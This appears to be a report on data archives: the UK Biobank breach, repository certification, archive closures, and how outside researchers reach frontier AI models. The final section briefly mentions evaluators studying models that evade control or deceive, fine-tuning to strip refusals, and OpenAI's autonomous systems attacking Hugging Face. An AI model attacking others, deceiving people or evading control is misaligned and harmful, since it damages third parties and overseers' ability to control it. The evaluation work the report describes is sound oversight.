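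Neither the ICO nor the research ethics authorities appear to have announced a decision by early December. The ICO has asked UK Biobank about the breach and is separately looking into whether someone else committed a crime by taking the data. British prosecutors may have little chance of reaching a suspect in China. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) says the authority is investigating whether there was a serious breach of the ethics approval. That approval was due for review in April 2026, but the authority had granted UK Biobank's request for a six-month extension, which moved the review to about October.

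### Open access or tighter checks

Open access has produced a great deal of research. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used UK Biobank and contributed to over 18,000 papers. Between 2012 and mid-2024 it supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects, or over 300 a year. By comparison, outside researchers began about 20 projects a year with restricted data from the US Census Bureau, which fingerprints them and reviews every result. Many of UK Biobank's users would probably have chosen another dataset if they had faced the same process.

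Tighter checks would have slowed researchers down. UK Biobank estimated that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and such people are scarce. It also couldn't rely on blocking large files. A table with a row for each volunteer is suspicious, but a legitimate genetic study can produce a table with millions of rows, one for each point in the genome. A dishonest user could also avoid a size limit by splitting a stolen file into small pieces.

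The expense of checkers looks more reasonable beside the disruption caused by the closure. At £50,000 each, 80 checkers would cost £4 million a year, or about £1,300 for each of the 3,000 projects running in mid-2024. That would have raised the yearly price of a project paying the middle fee by about two-thirds. Because it had no checkers, UK Biobank had to suspend more than 28,000 researchers without warning and stop their analyses mid-run. Some said they might miss thesis deadlines or grant milestones.

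UK Biobank was already buying an automated system when the listings appeared, and had reason to prefer one that could handle its scale. In March 2026 it expected the system around the end of the year, but the detailed timetable in the June report ends between April and June 2027. In the meantime, it could have limited exports to what a smaller team could check. That would have frustrated researchers in 2024, but far less than losing the platform did in 2026.

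A model broker should settle this before it admits thousands of users, because it would be harder to impose afterwards. It would also have less room for error over logins than UK Biobank, whose researchers can do most of their work without exporting anybody's record. People who test a model need to see its answers, and a rival with enough of those answers could train an imitation. Checking exports alone would not prevent that. The broker would have to confirm who was using each account during the work, limit each project's queries, and look for unusual patterns in time to stop them.

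## Professional norms and repository certification

UK Biobank's certificate covered only information security, but data archives can earn certificates that cover much more of their work. The most common one relies on archives to review each other against norms most of them already shared.

### What archivists expect of each other

Archivists broadly agree that they should serve all eligible users equally and not judge what those users find. They should also preserve data faithfully, record any changes, credit the depositor and protect the people the data describe.

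Archives write these norms into their own policies. The *ICPSR Audit Report* (Dale, Choudhury and colleagues, 2006) quotes a mission statement committing ICPSR to "open and equitable access". In practice this means equal terms within each group of users, since members can download data that others have to pay for. The UK Data Archive says that data owners and data subjects trust it, among other things, to give authorised users access and to make sure data are suitably anonymised.

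ICPSR's *Repository Operations* describes the daily work behind some of the norms. Staff calculate a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, when data arrive and at every later step. If the file is corrupted, the code no longer matches. Like the UK Data Archive's curators, ICPSR's staff keep the commands they use to alter data. If a curator merged everyone over 85 into one age group to protect the oldest respondents, a colleague could see exactly what had changed and repeat it on the original file. ICPSR also collects references to publications that use its data, so depositors can see how others have used their data.

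The norm against judging findings is harder to find in writing. ICPSR's curators look for undocumented codes and inconsistent answers, and their listed checks don't cover whether the depositor drew the right conclusions. But staff decide which data to accept and how much work to put into them, which leaves some room for their own preferences.

Enforcement of archives' obligations is uneven. Depositors can hold an archive to its contract with them, and data protection law covers respondents. Professional associations publish codes of ethics, but data archivists don't need a licence, so an association can't bar anyone from the profession the way a medical regulator can. Shared technical standards help a little. Many archives describe their data using the Data Documentation Initiative, a metadata standard that ICPSR helped to create and now leads. A record in this format has a place for details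 such as the wording of a question, so other archivists can see what is missing, but they can't tell from it whether an archive treated two users alike. Other archives apply most of the remaining pressure through certification, which CESSDA requires of its members' archives.

### How an archive earns the CoreTrustSeal

CoreTrustSeal is a non-profit foundation under Dutch law. Its seal replaced the Data Seal of Approval in 2017. ICPSR was among the first six archives to earn the earlier seal, according to ICPSR's *CoreTrustSeal*. The foundation revises its requirements every three years after public consultation. CoreTrustSeal (2025) published the current version in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

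CoreTrustSeal sets sixteen requirements for repositories. Six concern the organisation, including its mission, funding, expertise and continuity plans. Seven cover the handling of data from deposit to reuse, and three cover storage, technical systems and security. All are mandatory and weighted equally, so a repository cannot make up for weak governance with excellent storage.

Applicants write a statement for each requirement, link it to public documents as evidence, and mark the requirement as "implemented" or "in progress". They can show reviewers confidential documents, but CoreTrustSeal deletes these afterwards, so the statement has to summarise them. The review starts once the applicant has paid a €3,000 fee.

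Two reviewers from archives that already hold the seal then read the application. Under CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026), they can first check whether the applicant is eligible. A website that only stores whatever people upload is not, because applicants must actively preserve data for a defined group of users. The reviewers then accept each requirement or ask for a revision, which they can do even for a broken link. They must explain what the applicant should do and which changes are essential. If the two disagree, CoreTrustSeal's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) let the board bring in a third reviewer.

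CoreTrustSeal's *Application and certification process* gives reviewers two months to read each version, the board two weeks to respond, and the applicant three months to revise. An applicant can submit up to five versions. Using all the time allowed would take about 24 months, roughly the scheme's limit for the whole process. The board makes the final decision and publishes successful applications but keeps the others confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many archives failed or gave up.

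The seal is valid for three years. An archive gets a reminder six months before its seal expires and stays on the public list for six months after it expires, which gives it a year to renew. Reviewers check whether the archive has dealt with earlier comments and finished what it had marked as in progress. If it hasn't, it must explain why.

This leniency matters most for continuity. Under CoreTrustSeal's draft of the 2023–2025 requirements, an archive without a written successor agreement could claim no more than "in progress" for continuity. But an archive can earn the seal with some requirements still in progress, so a certified archive may have nobody committed to taking over its data. In June 2026, CoreTrustSeal (2026) acknowledged that continuity is among the hardest requirements for many archives to meet, especially small ones, and endorsed a template to help archives plan for closure.

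### ISO 16363 and its auditors

CoreTrustSeal's *Statutes* describe its seal as the core level of certification. The German nestor Seal is the next level, and formal certification under ISO 16363 is the highest. A committee that sets data standards for space agencies developed this international standard, but it applies to all digital repositories. Its second edition appeared in March 2025. Like the CoreTrustSeal, it draws on the Open Archival Information System, a widely used model of what an archive must do to keep information usable.

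An outside body audits the repository against the standard. A companion standard, ISO 16919, sets rules for the auditors so that an accreditation body can check their competence. Its 2025 edition, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of candidate trustworthy digital repositories*, clarifies how auditors may work remotely. PTAB, a British company, was the first organisation accredited to carry out these audits, as Giaretta announced in *ISO certification of trusted repositories*.

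CoreTrustSeal's reviewers are volunteers, but professional auditors charge for their time. When Dale and three colleagues audited ICPSR, their site visit took two and a half days. At an assumed €1,000 per person per day, a visit like that would cost €10,000, excluding the time needed to write a report.

The difference in cost helps explain why the seal is much more common. In slides for a Slovenian workshop, Dolinar (2025) counted 263 certified repositories, of which 133 had a valid certificate in November 2025. About 50 earn or renew the seal each year. CoreTrustSeal gave a figure of 160 on its home page in December, perhaps because it included recently expired seals. ISO certificates appear to be far rarer. Between 2010 and 2012, ICPSR assessed itself against ISO 16363 and the checklist that preceded it (ICPSR, 2019), but its published history of certifications does not include an ISO certificate.

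| | CoreTrustSeal | ISO 16363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Two volunteers from certified archives, then the board | Outside auditors, who can be accredited under ISO 16919 |
| How they assess | Written statements and linked documents, with no site visit | External audit, partly remote in some cases |
| Price | €3,000, with some discounts and waivers | Higher, because auditors charge for their time |
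| Valid certificates in late 2025 | 133 to 160 | Probably very few |

### What auditors found at ICPSR

The ICPSR audit shows what a visit can add. Dale and colleagues carried it out for the Center for Research Libraries between August 2005 and March 2006, partly to test a draft checklist. The audit therefore predates both schemes, and Dale and colleagues warned readers not to treat it as definitive. They put questions to ICPSR in advance, interviewed ten of its staff and inspected the server rooms. They did no detailed technical testing, but asked the technical staff how they would respond to possible problems.

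Their verdict was favourable. In 44 years ICPSR had lost only one collection that it couldn't recover from its own copies, and it obtained a replacement from another archive. But it had no formal disaster plan, and it kept both backup copies within two miles of each other. Backup power units stood on the floor of a machine room that had water pipes. Staff sometimes used three different names for the same part of the system and struggled to understand one another. Someone reviewing ICPSR's policies remotely could have noticed the missing disaster plan, but probably not the inconsistent names or the power units on the floor.

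In a review attached to the audit, Nancy McGovern, a member of ICPSR's council, reported that the archive managed original files less thoroughly than the versions it had prepared for users. Some originals were in ageing formats and had too few copies, even though they contained information that staff had removed from the public versions.

The auditors noted that ICPSR got half its revenue from grants, which "can be volatile". The University of Michigan provided much of the infrastructure free of charge and could stop. A new endowment for preservation held just $5,000. The auditors considered it "of greater concern" that ICPSR had no successor. It had approached several data centres, but all declined because of the archive's size and the cost of looking after it. The auditors suggested finding separate homes for individual collections. They also asked ICPSR to document its procedures, agree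 on its terminology, include preservation costs in large contracts and rely less on grants.

ICPSR acted on much of this. It amended its deposit agreement, which had not explicitly allowed staff to convert files to new formats, and employed a full-time digital preservation officer. Lyle (2019) also credits the process with new policies and a disaster plan. ICPSR's reserve grew from about 15% of its annual budget at the time of the audit to about a third in 2025.

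ICPSR's reliance on grants did not fall, however. Sponsored awards made up 73% of its revenue in fiscal 2024. The auditors' 50% may have treated overheads differently, but the gap is too large to suggest a decline. An assessment is more likely to lead to change when the archive can solve the problem itself. Managers could write a disaster plan, but they could not make universities pay enough to replace federal funding.

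ICPSR had already found many of the technical weaknesses by completing the checklist itself, so the auditors deserve only part of the credit. This supports CoreTrustSeal's reliance on self-assessment, at least for archives willing to admit their faults.

### Does certification make a difference?

Archives generally report that certification helps them. ICPSR learned of "several areas for improvement" during its latest recertification, completed in 2024. The Archaeology Data Service, a British archive, believes the seal reassures depositors, funders and users. FIDELIS (2025), a European project that coached applicants, reports that they became more confident and wrote better self-assessments. But all three have an interest in the scheme's success, and applicants can write better self-assessments without improving their archives.

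There seems to be no good study of whether certified archives attract more data, serve more users or survive longer. A simple comparison with uncertified archives would mislead, because well-run archives are more likely to apply. Researchers could instead compare changes in deposits and downloads at newly certified archives with changes over the same period at similar archives that applied a few years later. They could also trace the 130 repositories in Dolinar's count that no longer had a valid seal. Some were probably renewing, while others may have closed or decided the seal was not worth the effort.

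The seal is at least affordable. Its fee comes to €1,000 a year, less than 0.4% of the median budget in the survey of CESSDA's national archives. Staff time probably costs more than the fee, but a small archive that cannot afford a full audit can still have two experienced outsiders read its plans. An archive whose staff complete six reviews during its certification period gets a third off its next fee, and reviewers can learn how other archives solve common problems.

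But the reviewers and applicants belong to a small community. ICPSR's Jared Lyle serves on CoreTrustSeal's board. Hervé L'Hours of the UK Data Archive was its vice-chair and then chair during the 2021–2024 term, according to UK Data Service's *The UK Data Archive recertifies under the CoreTrustSeal* (2025). Both archives have renewed their seals since 2024. There is no sign that either man influenced his own archive's case. The scheme needs people with their experience, but reviewers may go easy on colleagues who could later review them, and confidentiality makes this hard to detect.

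### What the seal does not cover

CoreTrustSeal asks archives to explain their conditions of use and how they check that users comply, but not to report how many researchers they have refused or whether a depositor's critics waited longer than other applicants. An archive that looks after its data well could therefore treat critics unfairly and still be certified.

Certification requires an archive to have adequate funding and clear governance, but not to be independent of its funder. One funder can provide all the money and set the terms. The UK Data Archive renewed its certification in July 2025 even though the service it leads could not survive without the ESRC.

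The reviewers read an archive's security policies but do not try to break in or pose as a dishonest researcher, so both large archives also undergo other assessments. The UK Data Archive is certified under ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus, a scheme backed by the British government. ICPSR took part in a 2024 assessment by Trusted CI, an NSF cybersecurity programme, and got the highest rating in three areas and the second highest in the other thirteen. Even if an archive does well in such assessments, an approved researcher could still lend someone a login, as happened at UK Biobank.

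A model broker could not earn the CoreTrustSeal without preserving something for the long term, but most of the requirements would suit it. In its *Review of CoreTrustSeal Applicability to non-Preservation (Trustworthy) Data Services*, the UK Data Service concluded that all but two of them apply to any data service. Finding reviewers would be harder. CoreTrustSeal can choose them from more than a hundred certified archives, but if there were only three model brokers, each would have to review its rivals. Paid auditors would be a better choice, especially if the broker also hired them to test its defences against a dishonest user.

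## What happens when an archive loses its funding

A certified archive can still disappear. BIIACS, a Mexican archive of social science data, earned the forerunner of the CoreTrustSeal certification in 2013 after committing to keep its data in perpetuity. It closed in 2018. By 2023 the archive had named no successor, its website no longer offered the data, and the permanent identifiers it had issued no longer worked.

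### How many repositories close

Strecker, Pampel and colleagues came across BIIACS while counting closures in re3data, an international registry of research data repositories, for *Disappearing repositories* (2023). In January 2023 the registry listed 3,069 repositories, of which 191 (6.2%) had closed. The researchers could date the opening and closure of 158, which had operated for between one and 57 years, with a median of 12.

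No reason could be found for 120 of the 191 closures. Of the rest, 37 repositories closed because the parent organisation was restructuring or considered the job done, and 27 because they lost funding. Technical problems contributed to five closures and hacking to two. Lack of money may have played a part in more than 27 closures, since organisations often restructure to save money.

Eighty-four repositories named another repository that had taken their data, and 23 kept limited access, for example through a basic file server. Ninety did neither, so their data may be lost, although some depositors probably had their own copies and some transfers may have gone unannounced. In three cases the new repository later closed too, and in one of those the data could not be traced any further.

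The 6.2% figure probably understates the risk. The registry started in 2012, so it missed many earlier closures, and some of the repositories it lists are still young. The registries OpenDOAR and ROAR would be less useful for measuring closures because they focus on current repositories, according to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026).

*Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) cites a study that followed 326 biological databases from a 1997 catalogue and found that 62.3% were dead 18 years later. This is equivalent to losing about 5% of the remaining databases each year. The survivors tended to have long-term funding from an institution or government, while the others relied more on temporary grants. Many of these databases were probably small projects, so a national archive may face a lower risk.

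### Four organisations that lost their funders

The following cases differ in how much warning the staff had and in who was able to take over.

| | What it offered | Notice | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and Humanities Data Service, 2008 | British humanities data | 10 months | Some of its host universities, separately |
| Roper Center, 2015 | Opinion polls | About a year | Cornell University |
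| TAIR, 2013 | Information on plant genes | 4 years | A non-profit founded by its staff |
| NBII, 2012 | American data on species and ecosystems | 7 months | Libraries saved copies of the website |

The Arts and Humanities Data Service (AHDS) had a central office at King's College London and centres at five other universities, each covering different subjects, according to King's College London's *Arts and Humanities Data Service*. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and Jisc funded it. On 14 May 2007 the AHRC announced that it would stop funding the service at the end of March 2008, and Jisc later decided to withdraw as well.

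*Arts and Humanities Research Council and the AHDS part ways* (Bellamy, 2007) includes a statement in which the AHRC argued that universities now had enough technical knowledge to look after digital material themselves. Rusbridge (2007) disagreed in *Arts and Humanities Data Service decision*. Only five British university repositories claimed to hold datasets, and most had struggled to collect simple text documents, let alone the complicated websites that humanities projects produced. Rusbridge also mentioned a funding crisis, so the council may have wanted the savings whether or not universities were ready.

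At the same time, the AHRC stopped requiring grant holders to deposit their material and required them only to keep it accessible for three years after the grant. An example in Rusbridge's *Arts and Humanities Data Service... next steps?* (2007) shows how little that might achieve. HOTBED, a performing arts project whose data the AHDS held, had ended in 2004, and the project's own website did not seem to work when Rusbridge tried it in July 2007.

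Each collection's fate depended largely on its host university. The archaeology centre at York kept some AHRC funding. The history centre at Essex closed on 31 March 2008 and reopened the next day as part of the UK Data Archive, according to the History Data Service. *Plus ca change, plus cest la meme chose* (Deswarte, 2009) reports that it held more than 650 studies. Rusbridge had expected the history data to be safe because the ESRC had recently given the Archive another five years' funding, and because removing the data would probably cost more than keeping them. But he couldn't predict what would happen to the performing and visual arts collections.

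Humanities researchers also lost a national service that could advise them before they created their data. King's Digital Lab, which inherited the AHDS website, took it offline in September 2017. The lab stored a complete copy but guaranteed access on request for only two years, according to its *Arts and Humanities Data Service*.

### A new host and a new source of income

The Roper Center, an American archive of opinion polls founded in 1947, had been at the University of Connecticut since 1977. In November 2014 the center and the university announced that they would part at the end of the following year. UConn Today's *UConn, Roper Center to Part Ways* (2014) explains that the university had a tight budget and a new academic plan, and wanted to spend the money on social science staff and students instead.

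Roper could look for another home because it is a separate non-profit corporation whose board contracts with a university to run it. The board set up a search committee, invited proposals, visited Cornell and negotiated terms. Price (2015), in *Acquisitions*, reports that Cornell won what it called a "highly competitive" selection. The archive was due to move on 7 November 2015, with more than 22,000 datasets.

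Roper later described the agreement in its certification application, CoreTrustSeal's *Roper Center for Public Opinion Research* (2021). The agreement's essential terms included uninterrupted access for users, secure backups and the immediate appointment of key staff. The corporation owns any intellectual property that Cornell develops for the archive, which should make another move easier. But Cornell had to build up a full team, which suggests that many of the Connecticut staff did not move with the data.

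The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) could not move to another host, so its staff changed who paid for it. TAIR's curators read research on a small plant that biologists use as a model, and record the findings about each gene. NSF had provided almost all of TAIR's money since 1999, but in 2009 it told the staff that it would cut the grant by 25% a year and end it in 2013. NSF also helped fund a new portal for data on the plant, but the portal still relied on TAIR for much of its curated information.

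TAIR's four remaining staff founded a non-profit organisation, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began collecting subscriptions in January 2014. They based universities' prices on how much they used the database rather than on their size, since Florida State University used it little while the much smaller Dartmouth College used it heavily. Subscribers see new information immediately, and everyone else can download it free after a year. Early access gives universities a reason to pay, but ICPSR cannot sell it for data that its sponsors have made free from the start.

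Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, close to TAIR's 1999 budget before adjusting for inflation. Visits in autumn 2015 were only about 2% below those in the same weeks of 2013, and 98% of academic institutions renewed. Reiser and colleagues attribute this partly to TAIR's large international audience and the lack of a close substitute. They advise some other databases that lose their grants to join a larger resource or deposit their data in a university repository instead of trying to charge for access.

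TAIR survived, but with less capacity. Reiser, Proia and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Recent major changes to TAIR* that curation is slower than when NSF funding was at its peak. In 2022 they began a new description of the Arabidopsis genome, but everyone who had worked on TAIR's earlier versions had left. The team had to "start from scratch" and learned partly from online videos. The work took about 30 months instead of the planned 14, although relying on volunteers also contributed to the delay.

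TAIR may still depend on a few large payers. National subscriptions supplied 25% of its subscription revenue, according to *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024*, and by August 2025 TAIR had only one national subscriber.

### American federal data in 2012 and 2025

The National Biological Information Infrastructure (NBII) was a US Geological Survey programme that brought together several agencies' information on species, ecosystems and disease. Its budget fell from $7 million in 2010 to nothing in 2012 (Zielinska, *Budget Cuts Shutter Biodiversity Program*, 2012). The Survey announced the closure on 3 June 2011 (Information Today, *A Year of Exceptional Budget Challenges*, 2012) and took the website down on 15 January 2012.

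Before the site closed, NBII published lists of what would happen to each application and database. Libraries harvested the website to preserve it, according to Free Government Information's *NBII goes dark. Libraries do what they do* (2012). The agencies that had supplied the information presumably kept their own records, but users no longer had a single place to search them. A saved copy of a website is only a partial replacement because it may not include the database behind a search page.

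The US National Library of Medicine managed a similar change better when it reorganised its toxicology databases in 2019. It announced the moves in advance and transferred information on chemicals to PubChem, a larger database. Several years later, Strecker and colleagues found that the library still had a page directing users to the new locations. The library had remained open, so it had staff to maintain that page.

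In 2025, researchers worried that the US government might remove data even where it could afford to keep them. That January, news organisations reported that datasets seemed to have disappeared from Data.gov, the federal catalogue. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) explains that the law covers how agencies add information to the catalogue, but not whether or how they may remove it. Agencies must give adequate notice before they end a significant information product, although the only specific guidance appears to date from 2005. The law also doesn't explicitly require them to track versions of a dataset, which makes it harder to tell whether someone has altered one.

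ICPSR's staff downloaded more than 1,500 datasets they thought were at risk. Other people contributed copies through DataLumos, ICPSR's repository for such data. By June 2025, ICPSR was also receiving data directly from federal employees preparing for closures. This may be more useful than downloading files from a website, because the employees may be able to supply missing documentation and explain how they produced the data. Other ICPSR staff were trying to recover data on sexual orientation and gender identity that had already been lost.

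The appeal for DataLumos brought in record donations. However, people may give generously in an emergency and then stop, while the files will need care for decades. ICPSR also relies on federal grants, so it is exposed to some of the same cuts as the agencies it is helping.

Volunteers can rescue only data that the public can download. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to most of its restricted data in July 2025, volunteers had no files to copy. A rescued dataset also can't replace the next round of a survey that the government has cancelled.

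### Reserves, successors, copies and promises

A reserve gives an archive time to find a new funder or host. Roper moved about a year after the announcement, and Connecticut hosted it throughout. An archive with no income would have to cover those months from its reserve. ICPSR's reserve equals about four months of its total budget, though membership dues would make it last longer.

A funder can provide the same protection by reducing its support gradually, as NSF did with TAIR. If it pays 75% of the usual grant in the first year, 50% in the second and 25% in the third, it spends one and a half years' funding and gives the staff three years to find an alternative. The AHRC's ten months' notice was much cheaper, but Rusbridge thought it left the AHDS little chance of planning an orderly exit.

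Archives can also promise to take over each other's collections. Roper belongs to the Data Preservation Alliance for the Social Sciences (Data-PASS), whose members include ICPSR. The alliance's articles of collaboration contain procedures for transferring a collection, and Roper expects its partners to preserve its data if it can't continue. Roper describes its data using the same standard as many other archives, so that a partner could take them over more easily.

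An agreement for one archive to take over another's collection works best when a small archive fails and a large one is healthy. ICPSR approached data centres in the 2000s about succeeding it, but its size put them off. A general cut in federal funding could also weaken several partners at once. And an archive that agrees to preserve a collection doesn't necessarily agree to employ the people who answered users' questions.

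Copies held elsewhere protect the files if they are independent of the original. Roper stores backups with Amazon, but under Cornell's contract, so if it left Cornell it would need new arrangements for those too. TAIR puts its free data releases in Zenodo, a separate repository, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. If Phoenix closed, researchers would still have those releases, but not the latest year of subscriber-only data.

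A host's promise is more reliable when the host has its own reasons to keep it. BIIACS committed to preserving its data permanently, but the data did not stay available, and Connecticut's priorities changed after almost 40 years. The history data at Essex were safer because they were part of a larger collection that the UK Data Archive already had money to maintain.

### What a new host cannot simply copy

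Files and documentation are the easiest things to transfer. Much of what staff know about them is never written down, and TAIR's experience shows that relearning it can take a long time even when the organisation survives. Another reason to give long notice is that it gives employees time to train their successors.

User agreements can be harder to transfer. Roper has signed agreements with more than 280 member institutions, and because the corporation remained the same legal entity when it changed hosts, it presumably did not have to renegotiate them all. When a university runs an archive as one of its departments, the contracts are often in the university's name, and a new operator may need the consent of both depositors and users to take over those contracts.

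Restricted data make closing an archive more work. In its June 2025 figures, ICPSR reported sending 164 packages of restricted data to 81 institutions and carrying out 439 disclosure reviews. If it closed, someone would have to make sure those institutions still followed the rules and eventually deleted their copies. UK Biobank struggled to confirm deletion at hundreds of institutions even while it was fully staffed. A successor would also need a secure system that the data owners accepted, and researchers could not continue their work until it had one.

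None of the four cases involved moving a large secure data service, so they offer little evidence of how long that would take. A service that brokers access to AI models would be even harder to move. It could transfer its records to another institution, but it would hold few files that researchers could use without the developers' cooperation.

### The trouble with learning from survivors

ICPSR and the UK Data Archive have each lasted about 60 years, but that alone doesn't show that their arrangements are the reason. Archives that closed may have had similar arrangements, and studying only those that lasted creates survivorship bias by leaving out the failures.

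A few archives could last for decades by chance alone. If 50 archives each faced the same yearly risk of closure as the biological databases, about 5%, roughly two would still be open after 60 years, even if their funding and management made them no safer than the rest. The real risk varies between archives and over time, so this does not show that ICPSR survived only by luck, but its age alone does not prove that membership fees kept it open.

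Studying only closed archives creates the opposite problem. Among closed repositories in re3data, Strecker and colleagues found that 26% of the shortest-lived quarter covered the humanities or social sciences, compared with 5% of the longest-lived quarter. These figures don't show that social science archives tend to close early, because the sample leaves out those that opened in the 1960s and never closed. The median age of 12 also describes only repositories that have closed.

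For a fairer test, researchers would list every social science archive open in, say, 1980, record how each was funded and governed, and find out which survived. They would still have to allow for the possibility that better archives attract better funding.

Failed archives matter as evidence because they can look much like the ones that survived. The Arts and Humanities Data Service had public funding, university hosts and specialist staff, like the UK Data Archive, and its history centre was in the Archive's building. In 2006 an observer might have cited both as evidence that this model works. A year later the Arts and Humanities Research Council decided that universities could do the service's work themselves, while the Economic and Social Research Council renewed its support for the Archive.

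## How outside researchers reach frontier AI models now

No archive holds the leading closed AI models, so researchers who want to study one need its developer's permission. Most get the same product as any other customer. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few evaluators work inside the companies, where they can see much more. However, the companies chose the evaluators and can limit what they publish.

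### Four levels of access

A language model uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next word in a text is. Researchers can have four levels of access to a model.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Send prompts and read the answers | Does the model give wrong advice about voting? |
| Internal values | See the probabilities of possible words, or the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Does the model recognise that somebody is testing it? |
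| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Could a user train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests? |
| Weights and training records | Inspect and alter the whole model, and trace how the developer made it | Did training reward the model for deceiving people? |

A developer can let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its internal values, so these are not strict steps. Mozilla found in 2024 that many developers already allowed fine-tuning through their paid services. Hurel and colleagues use a simpler scale of "black-box" access for querying, "grey-box" access for a limited view of internal values, and "white-box" access for the weights, design and training data.

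Researchers who can only query a model will find a reassuring result hard to interpret. If the model refuses a dangerous request, it may lack the knowledge or may only have learned to refuse. A researcher who can fine-tune the model can weaken its tendency to refuse and ask again. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager made an early attempt to match types of research with types of access, and recommended that developers build a research interface with more functions than the commercial one.

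*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and evaluators' time. The distinction matters because a team with the full weights and three days to study them could learn less than one with a good interface, the training documents and three months.

Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally, before release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal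 a gap in that monitoring. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about procedures is hard to dispute.

### Customers and research grants

Anyone who accepts a developer's terms can usually pay to query its released models. This is enough for much research on bias, errors and misuse. But researchers who test safeguards behave much like people trying to defeat those safeguards, so a developer may suspend the researchers' accounts. Mozilla studied six developers and found that few had an adequate appeals process. Most also gave too little information about changes to their models and filters, so a researcher who repeated an experiment might unknowingly be testing a different system.

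Some developers subsidise this access. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits could apply for up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year. If each question and answer cost one cent, $1,000 would pay for 100,000 exchanges. The credits covered only publicly available models. OpenAI reviewed applications once a quarter and took another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so an applicant who just missed a review could wait more than four months.

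OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists a wide range of subjects, including fairness, misuse and economic effects, so a critic could easily find one that covered their research. But OpenAI judged whether each proposal fitted its own priorities, and its FAQ describes an appeal only for suspended accounts. Anthropic has offered free credits for safety research through a similar programme, which in 2025 ruled out access to unreleased models because of the number of participants.

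A newer OpenAI programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, provides free access, training and support for scientific work, according to R&D World. It mainly helps scientists such as biologists use AI in their own fields, and does little for somebody who wants to know how the model was trained.

### Government institutes and outside evaluators

Governments have set up institutes that can test models before public release. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. These institutes mainly serve governments, which can change what the institutes look for. In 2025 the American centre's mandate shifted towards national security, including possible hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI systems. A university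 researcher studying how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers, for example, would have little reason to expect help from it.

Developers also invite specialist organisations to test models. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early checkpoints to study deception, cyberattacks and how long the model could work by itself. One of these evaluators was METR, a non-profit that has worked with five large developers. The developers have given METR access to their models and free use of them, but it is funded by donations, so it depends less on developers than a paid contractor would. It still cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

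The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three functions for outside assessors: checking that a developer's tests are sound, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and adding to the developer's capacity. An assessor who adds capacity is closer to an extra member of staff than to an independent critic.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. That summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which alarmed the public and the industry.

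Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic chose METR and says evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

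Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

An early example suggests that METR can publicly disagree with a developer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether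 its findings relied on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the evidence is incomplete, though they cannot check what was removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison overstates the outside researchers' independence, because Anthropic can choose and dismiss them, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards for what embedded evaluators should see and no agreed system for funding them. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so unlike METR, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers.

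### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit, studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company, studies their internal workings.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
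|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to evade control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Sets its own priorities within that run; a study of monitoring is planned |
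| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

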